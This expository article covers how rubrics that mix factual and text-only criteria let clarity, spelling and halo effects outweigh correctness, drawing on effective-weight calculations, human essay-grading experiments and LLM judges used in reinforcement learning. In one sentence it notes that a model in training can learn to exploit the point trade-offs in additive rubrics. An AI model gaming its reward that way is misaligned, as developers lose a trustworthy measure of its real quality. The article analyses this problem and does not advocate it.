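# How rubrics that mix several criteria shift graders toward what can be judged from the text alone

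## Two kinds of criteria and how a mixed rubric becomes one score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with point values, that a grader uses to score a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where some writers reserve the word for lists that also describe what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion. Researchers who build large language models have adopted rubrics and use the word more loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that work, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. The grader is now often an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare responses. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a newer use of these scores, developers train a model to raise the score that a judge gives its responses.

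Holistic scoring produces one judgment of the whole work, while analytic scoring produces a separate score for each criterion. Chen and colleagues add an "atomic" variety of analytic scoring, in which each criterion is a small yes-or-no question. The usual way to turn separate scores into one grade is additive aggregation, a weighted sum in which points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. A grader may also give an overall verdict, a single judgment of quality, in addition to the separate scores or instead of them.

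Many rubrics combine criteria that need outside evidence, such as factual correctness, with criteria that a grader can judge from the text alone, such as clarity. Combining them may shift the grade toward the second kind, even when the rubric gives most of the points to correctness.

### Grounded and text-only criteria

Suppose a teacher asks a pupil to name the capital of Canada and explain how it became the capital. The pupil answers that Queen Victoria chose Ottawa in 1867 because it was a safe distance from the American border and lay between the English- and French-speaking parts of the country. The teacher's rubric gives 50% of the points to correctness, 30% to clarity and 20% to thoroughness. The answer is clear, and it is thorough if that means supplying a person, a date and a reason. But the Queen chose Ottawa in 1857, and the teacher can't detect the mistake from the wording alone.

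Correctness is a grounded criterion, meaning that a grader can judge it properly only with something beyond the text, such as a source, a reference answer, a test or reliable knowledge of the subject. Text-only criteria are those a grader can judge by reading the response, such as clarity, thoroughness, tone, formatting and whether the response mentions a topic.

A grader can judge a factual criterion from the text alone if the criterion states the fact. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one language model write rubrics for training another and gave it a page of tips. According to the tips, a criterion should contain everything the grader needs to apply it "without requiring external search". Their example of a bad criterion is "Mentions the capital city of Canada"; the good version adds that the city is Ottawa. Similarly, a criterion about the 2023 Nobel laureates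 in physics has to list their names. The tips reject a criterion that only requires the response to be accurate, because it is too vague.

When the criterion states the answer, the grader only has to look for Ottawa in the response, because the rubric's author has already checked the fact. This is a presence criterion, a text-only criterion that a response satisfies by containing a stated item, whether or not the rest of the response is true. The pupil's answer passes. It would also pass "gives the year of the Queen's choice", even though its year is wrong, unless the author had written 1857 into the criterion. A list of presence criteria doesn't cover errors that its author did not foresee. If the pupil had added a sentence about the Queen's visit to Ottawa, which never took place, the result on every presence criterion would have been the same.

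Much also depends on who is grading. "Names the capital of Canada correctly" sends a grader who hesitates between Ottawa and Toronto to an atlas, while a Canadian applies it by reading. The same criterion is grounded for the one and in practice text-only for the other, provided that the knowledge is reliable. (A grader who feels sure that the capital is Toronto will not open the atlas either.)

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, met this difficulty with questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. They repeat the Ottawa rule because, they argue, no judge can fairly apply a criterion that rests on a native speaker's knowledge unless its author spells that knowledge out. They compared five LLM judges with native speakers who had graded the same responses. All five differed more from the native speakers'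 grades on cultural questions than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points, and they failed mainly on criteria that required unstated cultural reasoning. Only one native speaker graded each response, so we don't know how much two native speakers would have differed.

### Nominal and effective weight

The teacher's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are nominal weights, meaning the share of the points that the rubric assigns to each criterion. A criterion's effective weight is the share of the differences between total scores that it accounts for. The two can be very different. For example, a criterion on which every pupil gets the same score has an effective weight of zero, however many points it carries.

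Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, set out the calculation that is standard in educational measurement. Let Xᵢ be the score on criterion i and wᵢ its nominal weight. The total is

T = Σ wᵢXᵢ

and the effective weight of criterion i is

wᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, T) / Var(T).

Var(T), the variance, measures how widely the totals spread, and Cov(Xᵢ, T), the covariance, measures how far the scores on criterion i rise and fall with them. The shares sum to 1, because the numerators add up to Cov(T, T), which is Var(T). Written out in full, the numerator is

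wᵢ²Var(Xᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢwⱼCov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

So a criterion gains influence from a large nominal weight, from a wide spread of scores, and from moving together with the other criteria.

If a teacher can check everything, and the three sets of scores are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1.0 each, then each criterion contributes its squared weight to the variance of the total score. The contributions are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so correctness accounts for 0.25/0.38, or 66%, of the variance. This exceeds its nominal 50% only because the weights are squared, so 66% is the right baseline for what follows.

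If graders who cannot check correctness replace the teacher, they may give nearly everyone the same middling mark for it, so that its standard deviation falls to 0.3. Correctness then contributes 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225 to a total variance of 0.1525, or about 15%, which makes the criterion with the most points the least influential of the three. Or the graders may, without noticing, copy their clarity score into the correctness column. The total is then 0.8 times clarity plus 0.2 times thoroughness, and with standard deviations of 1.0, clarity accounts for 0.64/0.68 of the variance, or about 94%.

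| Graders' handling of correctness | Correctness | Clarity | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check it | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| They give nearly everyone the same score | 14.8% | 59.0% | 26.2% |
| They copy the clarity score (formula applied to the columns) | 58.8% | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| They copy the clarity score (traced to its origin) | 0% | 94.1% | 5.9% |

The two rows for copying differ because the formula counts whatever numbers are in the correctness column toward correctness, even though those numbers are actually clarity scores. Carlson (2014) proves more generally, in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, that a component's own contribution to the variance of a total has an unambiguous definition if and only if the components are uncorrelated. An effective weight will reveal graders who give flat scores, but it can miss graders who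 copy.

It can also make graders who guess look better than they are. If they assign correctness marks at random with a standard deviation of 1.0, correctness keeps its 66%, but all of it is noise. *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2016) separates signal from noise in a worked example of an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four free-response questions. The free-response part has 40% of the score range and accounts for 42% of the variance in what the exam is meant to measure, but 68% of the error variance.

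A criterion's effective weight can differ from its nominal weight even when every score is accurate. Colorado rates its high schools on pupils' achievement, their growth and their readiness for work or further study, with nominal weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. The state gave growth the most weight because it considers growth the better sign of how well a school teaches. But across 420 schools, Shear and Nath found that growth had the smallest effective weight, 28.7%, against 38.8% for achievement and 32.5% for readiness. This was because schools differed less on growth, which had a standard deviation of 12.9 points, compared with 21.8 for achievement and 19.2 for readiness. When they rescaled the three measures to have the same spread, growth's effective weight rose to 40.7%.

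Raising the nominal weight of correctness partly solves the problem for flat scores. In the pupil's case, the teacher would have to raise it from 0.5 to about 0.71, keeping the other two weights in proportion, to give correctness half of the variance. For copied scores, the same change makes the problem worse by raising clarity's real share from 94% to 98%. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) studied composite indicators, such as those that rank countries or universities. They found that correlations among the parts usually prevent developers from giving each part its intended importance, whatever weights they choose.

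### Four routes to a shifted grade

The shift can begin before any grading, when rubric writers choose the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reuses the Ottawa rule and the Nobel example. The authoring guidelines of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, add that criteria should be relatively easy to check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells the rubric writer to include specific facts only when highly certain of them. Each rule is sensible, since a false "fact" in a rubric would make graders mark down a correct answer. Criteria that follow these rules can still test knowledge; one in *GIM* that requires a length of 12 metres tests the calculation well enough. But the rules all favour criteria that a grader can check against the text of the response, and facts the writer is unsure of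 get left out. Because these are only instructions, they do not show how many grounded criteria rubric writers actually left out.

Rubric writers may also give too much weight to the wrong criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts put more weight on the less essential criteria. A language model playing five expert personas decided which criteria were essential, so this result reflects one model's disagreement with the experts as much as the experts' mistake. The paper also lists "ungrounded verification" among nine ways a rubric can fail. When Aich and colleagues planted that defect in 60 rubrics and asked a strong language model to name what was wrong, it did not recognise the defect in any of them.

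Another route is the halo effect, in which a grader's impression of one criterion, or of the work as a whole, changes the score on another criterion. The copied clarity scores are an extreme case. Even if a rubric allots only ten points to spelling and grammar, errors can lower the total score by far more than ten points because they also lower the marks for content.

Asking for an overall verdict can also shift grading toward what the text alone shows, because the grader, not the rubric, decides how much each criterion counts and may weight them very unequally. Researchers can estimate these weights by testing which criterion scores best predict the verdict. A grader who is unsure of the facts might reasonably give accuracy little weight, and the verdict would then depend mainly on the prose even if every separate score were honest.

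When a rubric adds up scores, high marks on one criterion can compensate for low marks on another even if the grader makes no errors. As Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli point out, the ratio of two nominal weights in a sum is a rate of exchange. With weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for thoroughness, losing a point of correctness lowers the score as much as losing one and two thirds points of clarity, and gaining one point each for clarity and thoroughness offsets it exactly. Aich and colleagues measure this compensation as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If correctness is the only essential criterion in the pupil's rubric, a wholly false answer can keep half the points. A model in training can learn to exploit this. Giving the graders an encyclopedia would reduce guessing and perhaps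 the halo effect, but it would not change the rate of exchange.

### True and illusory halo

High marks for clarity often accompany high marks for correctness. This correlation doesn't prove that graders are biased, because people who understand a subject tend to write about it clearly, and those who write carefully also tend to be careful with facts.

Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920 as a constant error in psychological ratings, and Cooper titled his 1981 review *Ubiquitous Halo*. Later writers divide the correlation between ratings into true halo, which comes from a real overlap between the qualities, and illusory halo, which comes from the rater. In *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2022) list three sources of illusory halo from earlier work: a general impression that affects every score, a single striking feature such as legible handwriting,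 and a failure to keep the criteria apart.

True halo is so hard to tell from illusory halo that Murphy and colleagues (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. In an earlier experiment, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, subjects rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the qualities shown were actually correlated. The correlations between ratings differed reliably only when the differences between the tapes were extreme. A strong correlation between scores is therefore poor evidence of either bias or a real link between the qualities.

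Eckes and Jin used a statistical model to separate raters whose scores follow the differing difficulty of the criteria from those who treat all criteria as one. In a study of trained raters of a German language exam for foreign students, they found no clear case of illusory halo among the 18 raters who used three criteria, but three cases among the 12 who used nine. Correcting for halo moved the examinees by about one rank on average. This is evidence against assuming that every rater shows halo, though the method was less sensitive here because each rater had marked few essays and many of the criteria were similar in difficulty. The study bears only indirectly on mixed rubrics, because the raters scored things like structure, vocabulary and completeness, which they could judge almost entirely from the text.

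Researchers can also compare ordinary graders with experts who are presumably less prone to halo, or give each criterion to a different grader so that nobody has a clarity score to copy. Eckes and Jin note the costs and warn that separate graders may all be swayed by the same striking feature. A better method is to write smooth and clumsy versions of one answer, with the same facts in both. If the clumsy version still states the facts intelligibly, a gap between the average correctness scores must come from the writing.

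## A well-written essay that did not answer the question

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, ran a similar experiment, but with two different essays instead of two versions of one. The raters believed a graduate student had written the essay for a midterm exam. The exam asked for a brief history of globalization, its economic, social and political impact, the effect of information technology on its speed, and an account of outsourcing and offshoring.

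The polished essay began as a piece that professional writers at the Social Science Research Council wrote for another purpose. It reads well and cites nothing. Rezaei and Lovorn call it the "Wrong Essay", which is a little strong, since it discusses the impact of globalization at length. But it spends about a sentence on history and never mentions outsourcing or offshoring. Rezaei and Lovorn wrote the complete essay themselves, with the help of online material. It covers the four parts in order, under separate headings, and ends with eight references. They then added 20 language errors, such as "egzisted", "iconomy" and "ledded".

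Each rater graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. Some raters were education students, mostly fairly new teachers, and the others were mainly business and marketing students. Almost none had been trained to use the rubric. It gave only 10 points to mechanics, meaning spelling, grammar and punctuation, so the complete essay should have lost at most 10 points for its errors, and the polished essay should have lost more than that for its omissions. Instead, the polished essay scored more than nine points higher.

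| Criterion | Points available | Polished essay | Complete essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization and clarity | 25 | 16.55 | 13.52 | +3.03 |
| Understanding and synthesis | 25 | 17.86 | 15.43 | +2.43 |
| Answering the question | 25 | 18.15 | 16.05 | +2.10 |
| Support and citations | 15 | 8.65 | 9.29 | −0.64 |
| Mechanics | 10 | 7.00 | 4.47 | +2.53 |
| Total | 100 | 68.21 | 58.77 | +9.44 |

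### Where the nine points came from

Mechanics accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gap, or just over a quarter. Most of the rest comes from the three large criteria, at least one of which should have favoured the complete essay. On the criterion for answering the question, an essay gets 14 to 19 points for "general knowledge" of the history of globalization, its implications, the role of information technology, and outsourcing and offshoring, and 7 to 13 points for "a little knowledge". An essay that doesn't mention outsourcing seems to belong in the lower of these two bands, but the raters gave it 18.15.

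The polished essay received 8.65 points for citations, although it has none and the rubric puts "no references" in the band from 0 to 3. The complete essay, which has eight references, scored only 0.64 points higher. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that the overall quality of the writing influenced the raters so much that they overlooked the missing sources. The raters may also have been lenient partly because the criterion covers supporting ideas and evidence, some of which the polished essay has, and because the exam question did not ask for citations. The data also contain an error, because the highest citation score is 22 on a scale that ends at 15.

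The raters penalized poor mechanics less than the rubric called for. By its descriptions, a nearly error-free essay would get 9 or 10 points, and an essay with errors in both spelling and grammar would get 2 or less, because the next band up requires proofread spelling. Had the raters followed these descriptions, the gap on mechanics would have been at least seven points. The actual gap was smaller, yet the complete essay also lost points on criteria that had nothing to do with spelling. Some raters took off these points on purpose. When Rezaei and Lovorn asked for reasons, several replied that a student who had not bothered to check her spelling deserved a poor grade.

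But the errors may not explain the whole gap. Rezaei and Lovorn write that errors were the complete essay's only problem, which is hard to accept. Parts of it are strings of notes, it cites bare web addresses, and one cited source is missing from the reference list. A careful rater could have marked it down for organization, the criterion with the largest gap, without caring about spelling. Although Rezaei and Lovorn call it the "Correct Essay", it also wrongly dates the Uruguay Round of trade talks to 1984–1995 instead of 1986–1994.

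A rater would need outside knowledge to catch that mistake, but only has to read an essay to see that it never mentions outsourcing or has no references. The experiment is therefore evidence more about the halo effect than about missing knowledge, because the raters could have checked the points on which they were too generous. A larger effect seems likely for facts that they could not check, but the experiment did not test this.

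### What the rubric changed

Because the raters graded the same essay twice, we can also ask whether the rubric brought them closer to the intended ranking.

| Raters | Rubric | Polished essay | Complete essay | Lead of the polished essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Without | 79.55 | 72.78 | 6.8 |
| Education students | With | 68.00 | 58.50 | 9.5 |
| Business students | Without | 67.83 | 73.10 | −5.3 |
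| Business students | With | 58.38 | 59.19 | −0.8 |

The rubric lowered every average score, but in both groups it lowered the complete essay's more than the polished essay's. Among education students, the polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 to 9.5 points. Business students preferred the complete essay by 5.3 points without the rubric, but rated the two about equally with it.

The leads in the last column come from subtracting the published means, and Rezaei and Lovorn did not test whether the leads changed significantly. The t-values they report for the drop in each group's scores imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for the education students' 2.7-point shift and about 1.9 points for the business students' 4.5-point shift. Chance could easily explain the first shift but is less likely to explain the second.

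Scores also varied more with the rubric, and the standard deviation rose from about 10 or 12 points to about 15. Relative to that spread, the education students' preference for the polished essay hardly changed, going from 0.66 standard deviations without the rubric to 0.63 with it. The business students' shift is harder to explain by the wider spread, because stretching the scale alone would have increased their preference for the complete essay, which instead nearly disappeared.

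Another problem is that everyone used the rubric second, so its effect is mixed up with the effect of a second look, in which a rater may well notice more misspellings. There was no control group that graded twice without a rubric to separate the two effects.

The participant counts also raise doubts about the main result. The paper gives a total of 326 participants, but its four groups add up to 336. More seriously, the criterion scores for the polished essay come from 287 raters, while the two groups that graded it had only 156 members. Those 156 gave it an average of about 62.8, so among the groups the paper describes, the polished essay led by about 4 points, not 9.4. The other 131 raters must have given it an average of nearly 75, and the paper does not explain who they were. The scores for each criterion include them, so we can't tell how the 4-point gap would divide among the criteria.

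Even the smaller gap is in the wrong direction. It comes entirely from the education students, whom Rezaei and Lovorn had expected to resist the influence of mechanics because they knew about rubrics and rater bias. It is fair to conclude that a rubric with 90 points for criteria other than mechanics failed to put the complete essay ahead. The evidence that the rubric made matters worse is much weaker. The pair of essays was also unusual, because Rezaei and Lovorn deliberately set knowledge and writing skill against each other. They think this mismatch is most likely among students writing in a second language, who may understand the subject better than they can write about it.

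### Errors when only content counts

An older experiment, published by Scannell and Marshall in 1966, avoids the problem of comparing two different essays. Trainee teachers graded versions of one exam answer that had the same content but different numbers of errors. According to Rezaei and Lovorn, the errors lowered the grades even though the graders were told to score content alone.

*It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011), a statistical review of such studies, reports results from 66 graders who had no training in scoring and marked writing at twelfth-grade level. Misspelling 3% of the words lowered the score by 0.59 standard deviations, and ten grammar errors lowered it by 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, these drops would take an average paper from the 50th percentile to about the 28th and the 32nd, respectively. Later experiments that vary one language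 feature at a time mostly find effects in the same direction.

These graders were supposed to score only content, so they had no mechanics score to copy into another column. Errors can therefore affect content marks even without a mixed rubric, and deleting the mechanics line would not be enough to protect those marks. Deleting it could even do harm if raters with nowhere else to penalize bad spelling penalized it under content. Alternatively, keeping the line might do harm by drawing attention to the spelling. To find out, researchers would have to give the same essay to some raters with a mixed rubric and to others with a content-only rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn's study doesn't settle this because it compared a mixed rubric with no rubric.

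### The layout of the rubric

Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, argue that what looks like a halo effect in the rater can come from the rubric. Most rubrics are grids that, for convenience, give every criterion the same number of levels, though there is usually no reason to think that, say, paragraphing has as many distinguishable levels as vocabulary. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they may fall back on an overall judgment or repeat the number they gave elsewhere. If it has too few, they can't record differences they see. Filling in the grid also tends to produce descriptions that overlap. In one rubric, a story with "a beginning and a complication" earned level 2 for form, and such a story almost by definition had the "two or more connected ideas" that earned level 2 for organization.

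Rezaei and Lovorn's rubric is a grid of this type. Each criterion has four columns: two for failing work, one headed "passing" and one headed "exceptional". The polished essay's averages on all five criteria, including citations, fall in the "passing" column. Individual raters may have varied widely around these averages, but this is what one would expect if many of them had chosen one column and used it for every criterion.

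Humphry and Heldsinger's evidence comes from a state writing test in Western Australia, in which about 200 trained raters a year scored some 87,000 pupils' stories on nine criteria. The totals clustered around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for a story given all ones, all twos or all threes. About 55% of pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that each rater's overall judgment was influencing the other scores. They had 27 raters score 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion, so nobody knew a story's other scores. The bunching persisted. Rewriting the descriptions to remove the overlaps reduced it only modestly. They then used a new rubric, with levels based on the differences assessors could see in about 100 sample stories. Paragraphing now had three levels and vocabulary seven. The bunching, which had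 appeared five years in a row, did not appear in any of the next three.

This is good evidence that the old rubric produced crude totals, but weaker evidence that raters had stopped relying on an overall impression. The new rubric changed several of the criteria as well as the number of levels. Because paragraphing is now scored only up to 2, a rater can no longer give a good story the same high number on every criterion, so the totals need not cluster at multiples of nine even if one overall impression still determines every score. The internal consistency of the scores hardly fell, from about 0.96 to 0.94.

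Australia later based its national writing test on the new rubric, but Humphry's (2020) *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing* gives reason to doubt that the rubric fixed the problem. Humphry still found pronounced patterns in scores across criteria, although the criteria had different numbers of levels. He thought perhaps the most likely reason was that a marker's overall impression influenced several scores, though the data could not settle the cause. Some scripts had two markers, so he could compare pairs of scores given by one marker with pairs split between two. In persuasive writing, a 6 for engaging the audience together with a 5 for ideas was 1.9 times as common when both scores came from the same marker.

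In Humphry's analysis, scores for audience, structure, ideas and persuasive devices seemed to depend little on the same marker's scores for paragraphing, sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. If anything, spelling scores followed scores for ideas more than the reverse. This doesn't fit a simple account in which poor mechanics lowers content scores. Humphry suggests that the order of the criteria may be partly responsible, since the marking guide puts audience first and spelling last. The scripts were also real, and few can have combined such a full answer with such bad spelling as Rezaei and Lovorn's complete essay did.

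However, this comparison cannot detect an effect that all markers share. If misspellings lower every marker's opinion of the ideas by the same amount, scores from one marker and scores from two will show the same effect. The test in which each rater scored a single criterion has the same weakness, since separate graders can share an impression, as Eckes and Jin warned. Scannell and Marshall avoided this problem by changing the errors and keeping the content fixed.

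## Spelling and vocabulary that change scores for content

Researchers can also change the errors and keep the content fixed when a rubric has a separate line for spelling. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* with essays by secondary school students who had been learning English for five years. The students had argued for or against the claim that people lose their independence as they come to depend on technology. With the help of experts, the researchers chose two good essays and two that would have failed, and adjusted all four to between 450 and 465 words.

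They then made two versions of each essay that differed only in spelling and punctuation. One had about one error per 100 words, or roughly 5 in the whole essay, and the other had seven per 100 words, or roughly 32. The errors included "articel", "conected", "mobilephone" and missing full stops.

The graders were 51 trainee English teachers in Kiel and Basel. Each graded all four essays, two with few errors and two with many. They first gave an overall mark, then scored seven criteria on four-level scales. Only one criterion covered spelling and punctuation.

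In a second experiment, 66 other trainees graded the same essays. Before they began, 30 of them, chosen at random, read a one-sentence warning that spelling errors strongly influence how teachers assess texts. The other 36 read a request to be balanced and fair. The table shows how many points the extra errors cost on each scale. (In the published means for the second experiment, two pairs of columns have swapped headings, because the group averages agree only if they change places. The figures below correct for this.)

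| Criterion | First experiment | Second, no warning | Second, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.52 |
| Grammar | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Vocabulary | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Organization of paragraphs | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Task completion | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Support of arguments | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
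| All criteria except spelling | 1.99 | 3.65 | 2.09 |

In the first experiment, the spelling errors significantly lowered the scores on every criterion except the introduction and conclusion. If a teacher added up the seven scores, the errors would lower the total by 3.39 points, and 59% of that loss would come from criteria other than spelling.

Only part of this effect is halo. A missing full stop runs two sentences together, which a grader can fairly count as bad grammar, and a misspelled word may suggest a weak vocabulary. The scores for arguments and paragraphs are clearer evidence of halo. The errors lowered the score for support of arguments by 0.20 points, about a quarter of the 0.78 points that separated the good essays from the failing ones. They lowered the score for organization of paragraphs by more than a third of the corresponding difference. Graders gave the overall mark first,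 which may have made the halo stronger, but Jansen and colleagues did not vary that order.

The warning reduced the loss on scales other than spelling from 3.65 points to 2.09, and the loss on support of arguments nearly disappeared. The loss on arguments shrank partly because warned trainees scored the arguments higher in the error-filled versions, and partly because they scored the same arguments lower in the clean versions. Good spelling had apparently made the arguments look better than they were. The warned trainees still penalized spelling errors on the spelling scale.

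The evidence that the warning worked is strong only for the support of arguments criterion. The effects on vocabulary and task completion were significant in a one-sided test but would narrowly fail a two-sided one, and the effects on the other three criteria were not significant. The size of the halo also varied a lot between samples. The trainees in the first experiment, who saw no warning, deducted about as many points on criteria other than spelling as the warned trainees in the second.

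### Which criteria influenced the others

In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) studied nine criteria at once, using unaltered texts. They had 200 trainee primary school teachers each score four of 34 short stories by sixth-graders in their fourth year of English. Most of the trainees had never assessed an English text. Two experienced teachers with intensive training in the rubric had scored the same stories beforehand, and the researchers treated their scores as the stories' true quality.

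For each criterion, they used all nine expert scores together to predict the trainees' score. Ideally, only the expert score for the same criterion would matter. A coefficient of 0.21 for spelling in the row for cohesion, for example, means that if two stories have equal expert scores on everything except spelling, and one is a standard deviation better on spelling, trainees on average score its cohesion 0.21 standard deviations higher. Cohesion here means the linking of sentences, and coherence means the logic of the storyline.

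| Criterion scored by trainees | Correlation with experts | Effect of the criterion's own quality | Effect of vocabulary | Effect of spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.28 |
| Spelling | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.26 | – |
| Complexity of grammar | 0.50 | 0.16* | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Correctness of grammar | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Punctuation | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cohesion | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
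| Communicative effect | 0.39 | 0.01* | 0.14* | 0.14 |
| Level of detail | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Coherence | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12* |

\* Not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Vocabulary and spelling were the main triggers of the halo effect, each influencing seven of the eight other criteria. Punctuation had weaker effects on four. Level of detail and communicative effect (how well a story holds the reader's attention) influenced no other score. Language therefore affected content scores more than the reverse.

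This may not hold for older students. Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues (2025), in *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, analysed 6,300 judgments of student essays by 315 trainee English teachers. They found that language quality and content both influenced scores for other qualities, but that these biases were much smaller than the effect of the quality being judged.

Vocabulary and spelling had their largest combined effects on the two grammar criteria, which the trainees judged fairly accurately. The halo was therefore not strongest on the criteria that were hardest to judge. In *Judgment accuracy in primary school EFL writing assessment*, an earlier analysis of the same 200 trainees, Trüb, Möller and colleagues (2025) found that the trainees agreed with the experts least on cohesion, level of detail, communicative effect and coherence. Vocabulary and spelling had modest effects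 on the last three, but the quality of the content often had no larger effect, and its coefficient for communicative effect was practically zero.

These coefficients are weaker evidence of halo than an experiment would give, because even good experts make errors and the qualities they scored are correlated. If an expert slightly misjudges a story's grammar, the vocabulary score may partly reflect how good the grammar actually is, and the analysis will then count a trainee's correct judgment of grammar as halo.

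### Errors that hide the content

Bad spelling can also make a text hard to understand. One sixth-grader's story begins, "The fater and the mater food, dont the Kid ried a Book." A grader who can't work out what happens can't give much credit for the plot, and in that case a low content score isn't bias. Trüb and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the lower end of their spelling scale includes impaired comprehension. Comparing trainees with experts doesn't solve it, because experienced teachers may decipher words that a beginner can't.

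In the experiments by Jansen and colleagues, both versions contained the same arguments, so the gap in scores can't be explained by poor spellers also arguing less well. The misspelled version could still have been harder to read, although errors like "conected" and "articel" are easy to understand. The effect of the warning is better evidence against this explanation, because the warning could not have made unreadable arguments readable, yet it nearly closed the gap in the scores for support of arguments. The warned trainees might have added points to the misspelled essays without reading them any better. But if they had done this across all criteria, the gap for paragraph organization should have shrunk too, and it hardly changed.

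Other experiments avoid the objection by varying something other than errors. Trüb and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Vögelin and colleagues in which richer vocabulary raised trainee teachers' scores for grammar and for the introduction and conclusion. In *Organisational quality of ESL argumentative essays* (2020), better organization raised the scores for all the other criteria, including spelling. Poor organization can make an argument hard to follow, but it doesn't make spelling harder to judge. The effect on spelling is therefore probably the clearest case of halo in these studies, although here structure affected the score for language.

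If a teacher suspects that spelling is obscuring the content, Trüb and colleagues suggest asking the pupil to read the text aloud.

### The order of the criteria

Humphry suspected that the order of the criteria might affect markers' scores. Kim (2020) tested whether order influences the halo effect, using essays about smoking in restaurants by Asian learners of English. Kim picked essays that were stronger on some criteria than on others, so that equal scores across the criteria would more likely be due to the grader than to the essay. Four experienced teachers scored the essays on one criterion per session, with sessions at least a week apart, and confirmed that 27 of the 30 used in the main experiment were uneven.

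Twelve newly trained Korean graders then scored the 30 essays three times, again at least a week apart. Kim later dropped one grader whose scores were erratic. A computer showed one criterion at a time beside the essay, and the graders could not go back to change a score. The order was content, organization, vocabulary and language use in one session, the reverse in another, and random in a third. Different groups went through the three sessions in different sequences, so that practice would not favour one order.

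To measure halo, Kim used a many-facet Rasch model, which explains each score by the writer's ability, the grader's severity and the difficulty of the criterion. It estimates all of these on one scale from the log-odds of getting score k rather than k − 1:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − C − D − Fₖ

where B is the writer's ability, C the grader's severity, D the criterion's difficulty and Fₖ the difficulty of that step up the scale.

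If graders give each essay much the same score on every criterion, the four criteria's estimated difficulties will be close together. The separation index compares the spread of these difficulties with the error in estimating them, so a higher value suggests less halo. It was 4.68 in the standard order, 4.36 in reverse and 6.44 in random order. It was 9.18 for the experienced teachers, who scored one criterion per session, but we can't tell how much of their advantage came from that procedure and how much from experience.

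Kim concludes that random order reduced halo, perhaps because it often separated similar criteria, such as content and organization. The study's other measures give less support. The average correlation between criteria was only slightly lower in random order, at 0.74 compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the other two orders. Scores for the same essay varied most across criteria in the standard order. The reverse order had the fewest graders flagged for halo, two of the 11, compared with three in random order and four in the standard order. The separation index can also mislead, because a grader who copied the content score into every column but always took off a point for organization would make the criteria look distinct.

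Still, the order did change the scores slightly. The same graders gave the same essays an average of 3.26 out of 7 for organization when the order was random, compared with 3.47 and 3.49 in the two fixed orders. This is direct evidence that the layout of a rubric can alter scores.

Putting language first may also tie the content scores more closely to the language scores, which matters more for a mixed rubric. The four correlations between content or organization scores and vocabulary or language use scores averaged 0.66 when content came first and 0.73 when language use came first. Such an increase would fit with earlier scores influencing later ones, but with 30 essays and 11 graders, it could be due to chance.

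### What training does

Trained graders still show halo, though usually only some of them do. Ayoobiyan and Ahmadi (2023), in *Detecting Halo Effects across Rubric Criteria in L2 Writing Assessment*, reported it in one of five experienced graders who had trained to score essays for IELTS, an English test. Even this count is uncertain, because they name the third grader, whose fit statistic was 0.62, but their rule looks for values far above 1 and would identify the second, with 1.56. They also cite earlier studies that found signs of halo in two of 15 highly trained graders and two of four professionals. In Kim's experiment, two of the 11 trained novices showed it in all three orders.

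We can't tell from these counts how much training helped, because none of them includes a comparison with untrained graders. Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) came closer in a study of retraining that divided 16 graders equally between online and face-to-face training. According to Ayoobiyan and Ahmadi, halo disappeared afterwards in at least some of the face-to-face group but persisted in the online group. With eight graders in each group, this is at most a hint that the form of training matters.

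Training may also fail to make up for a poor rubric, since the graders whose totals clustered in Humphry and Heldsinger's study had all been extensively trained.

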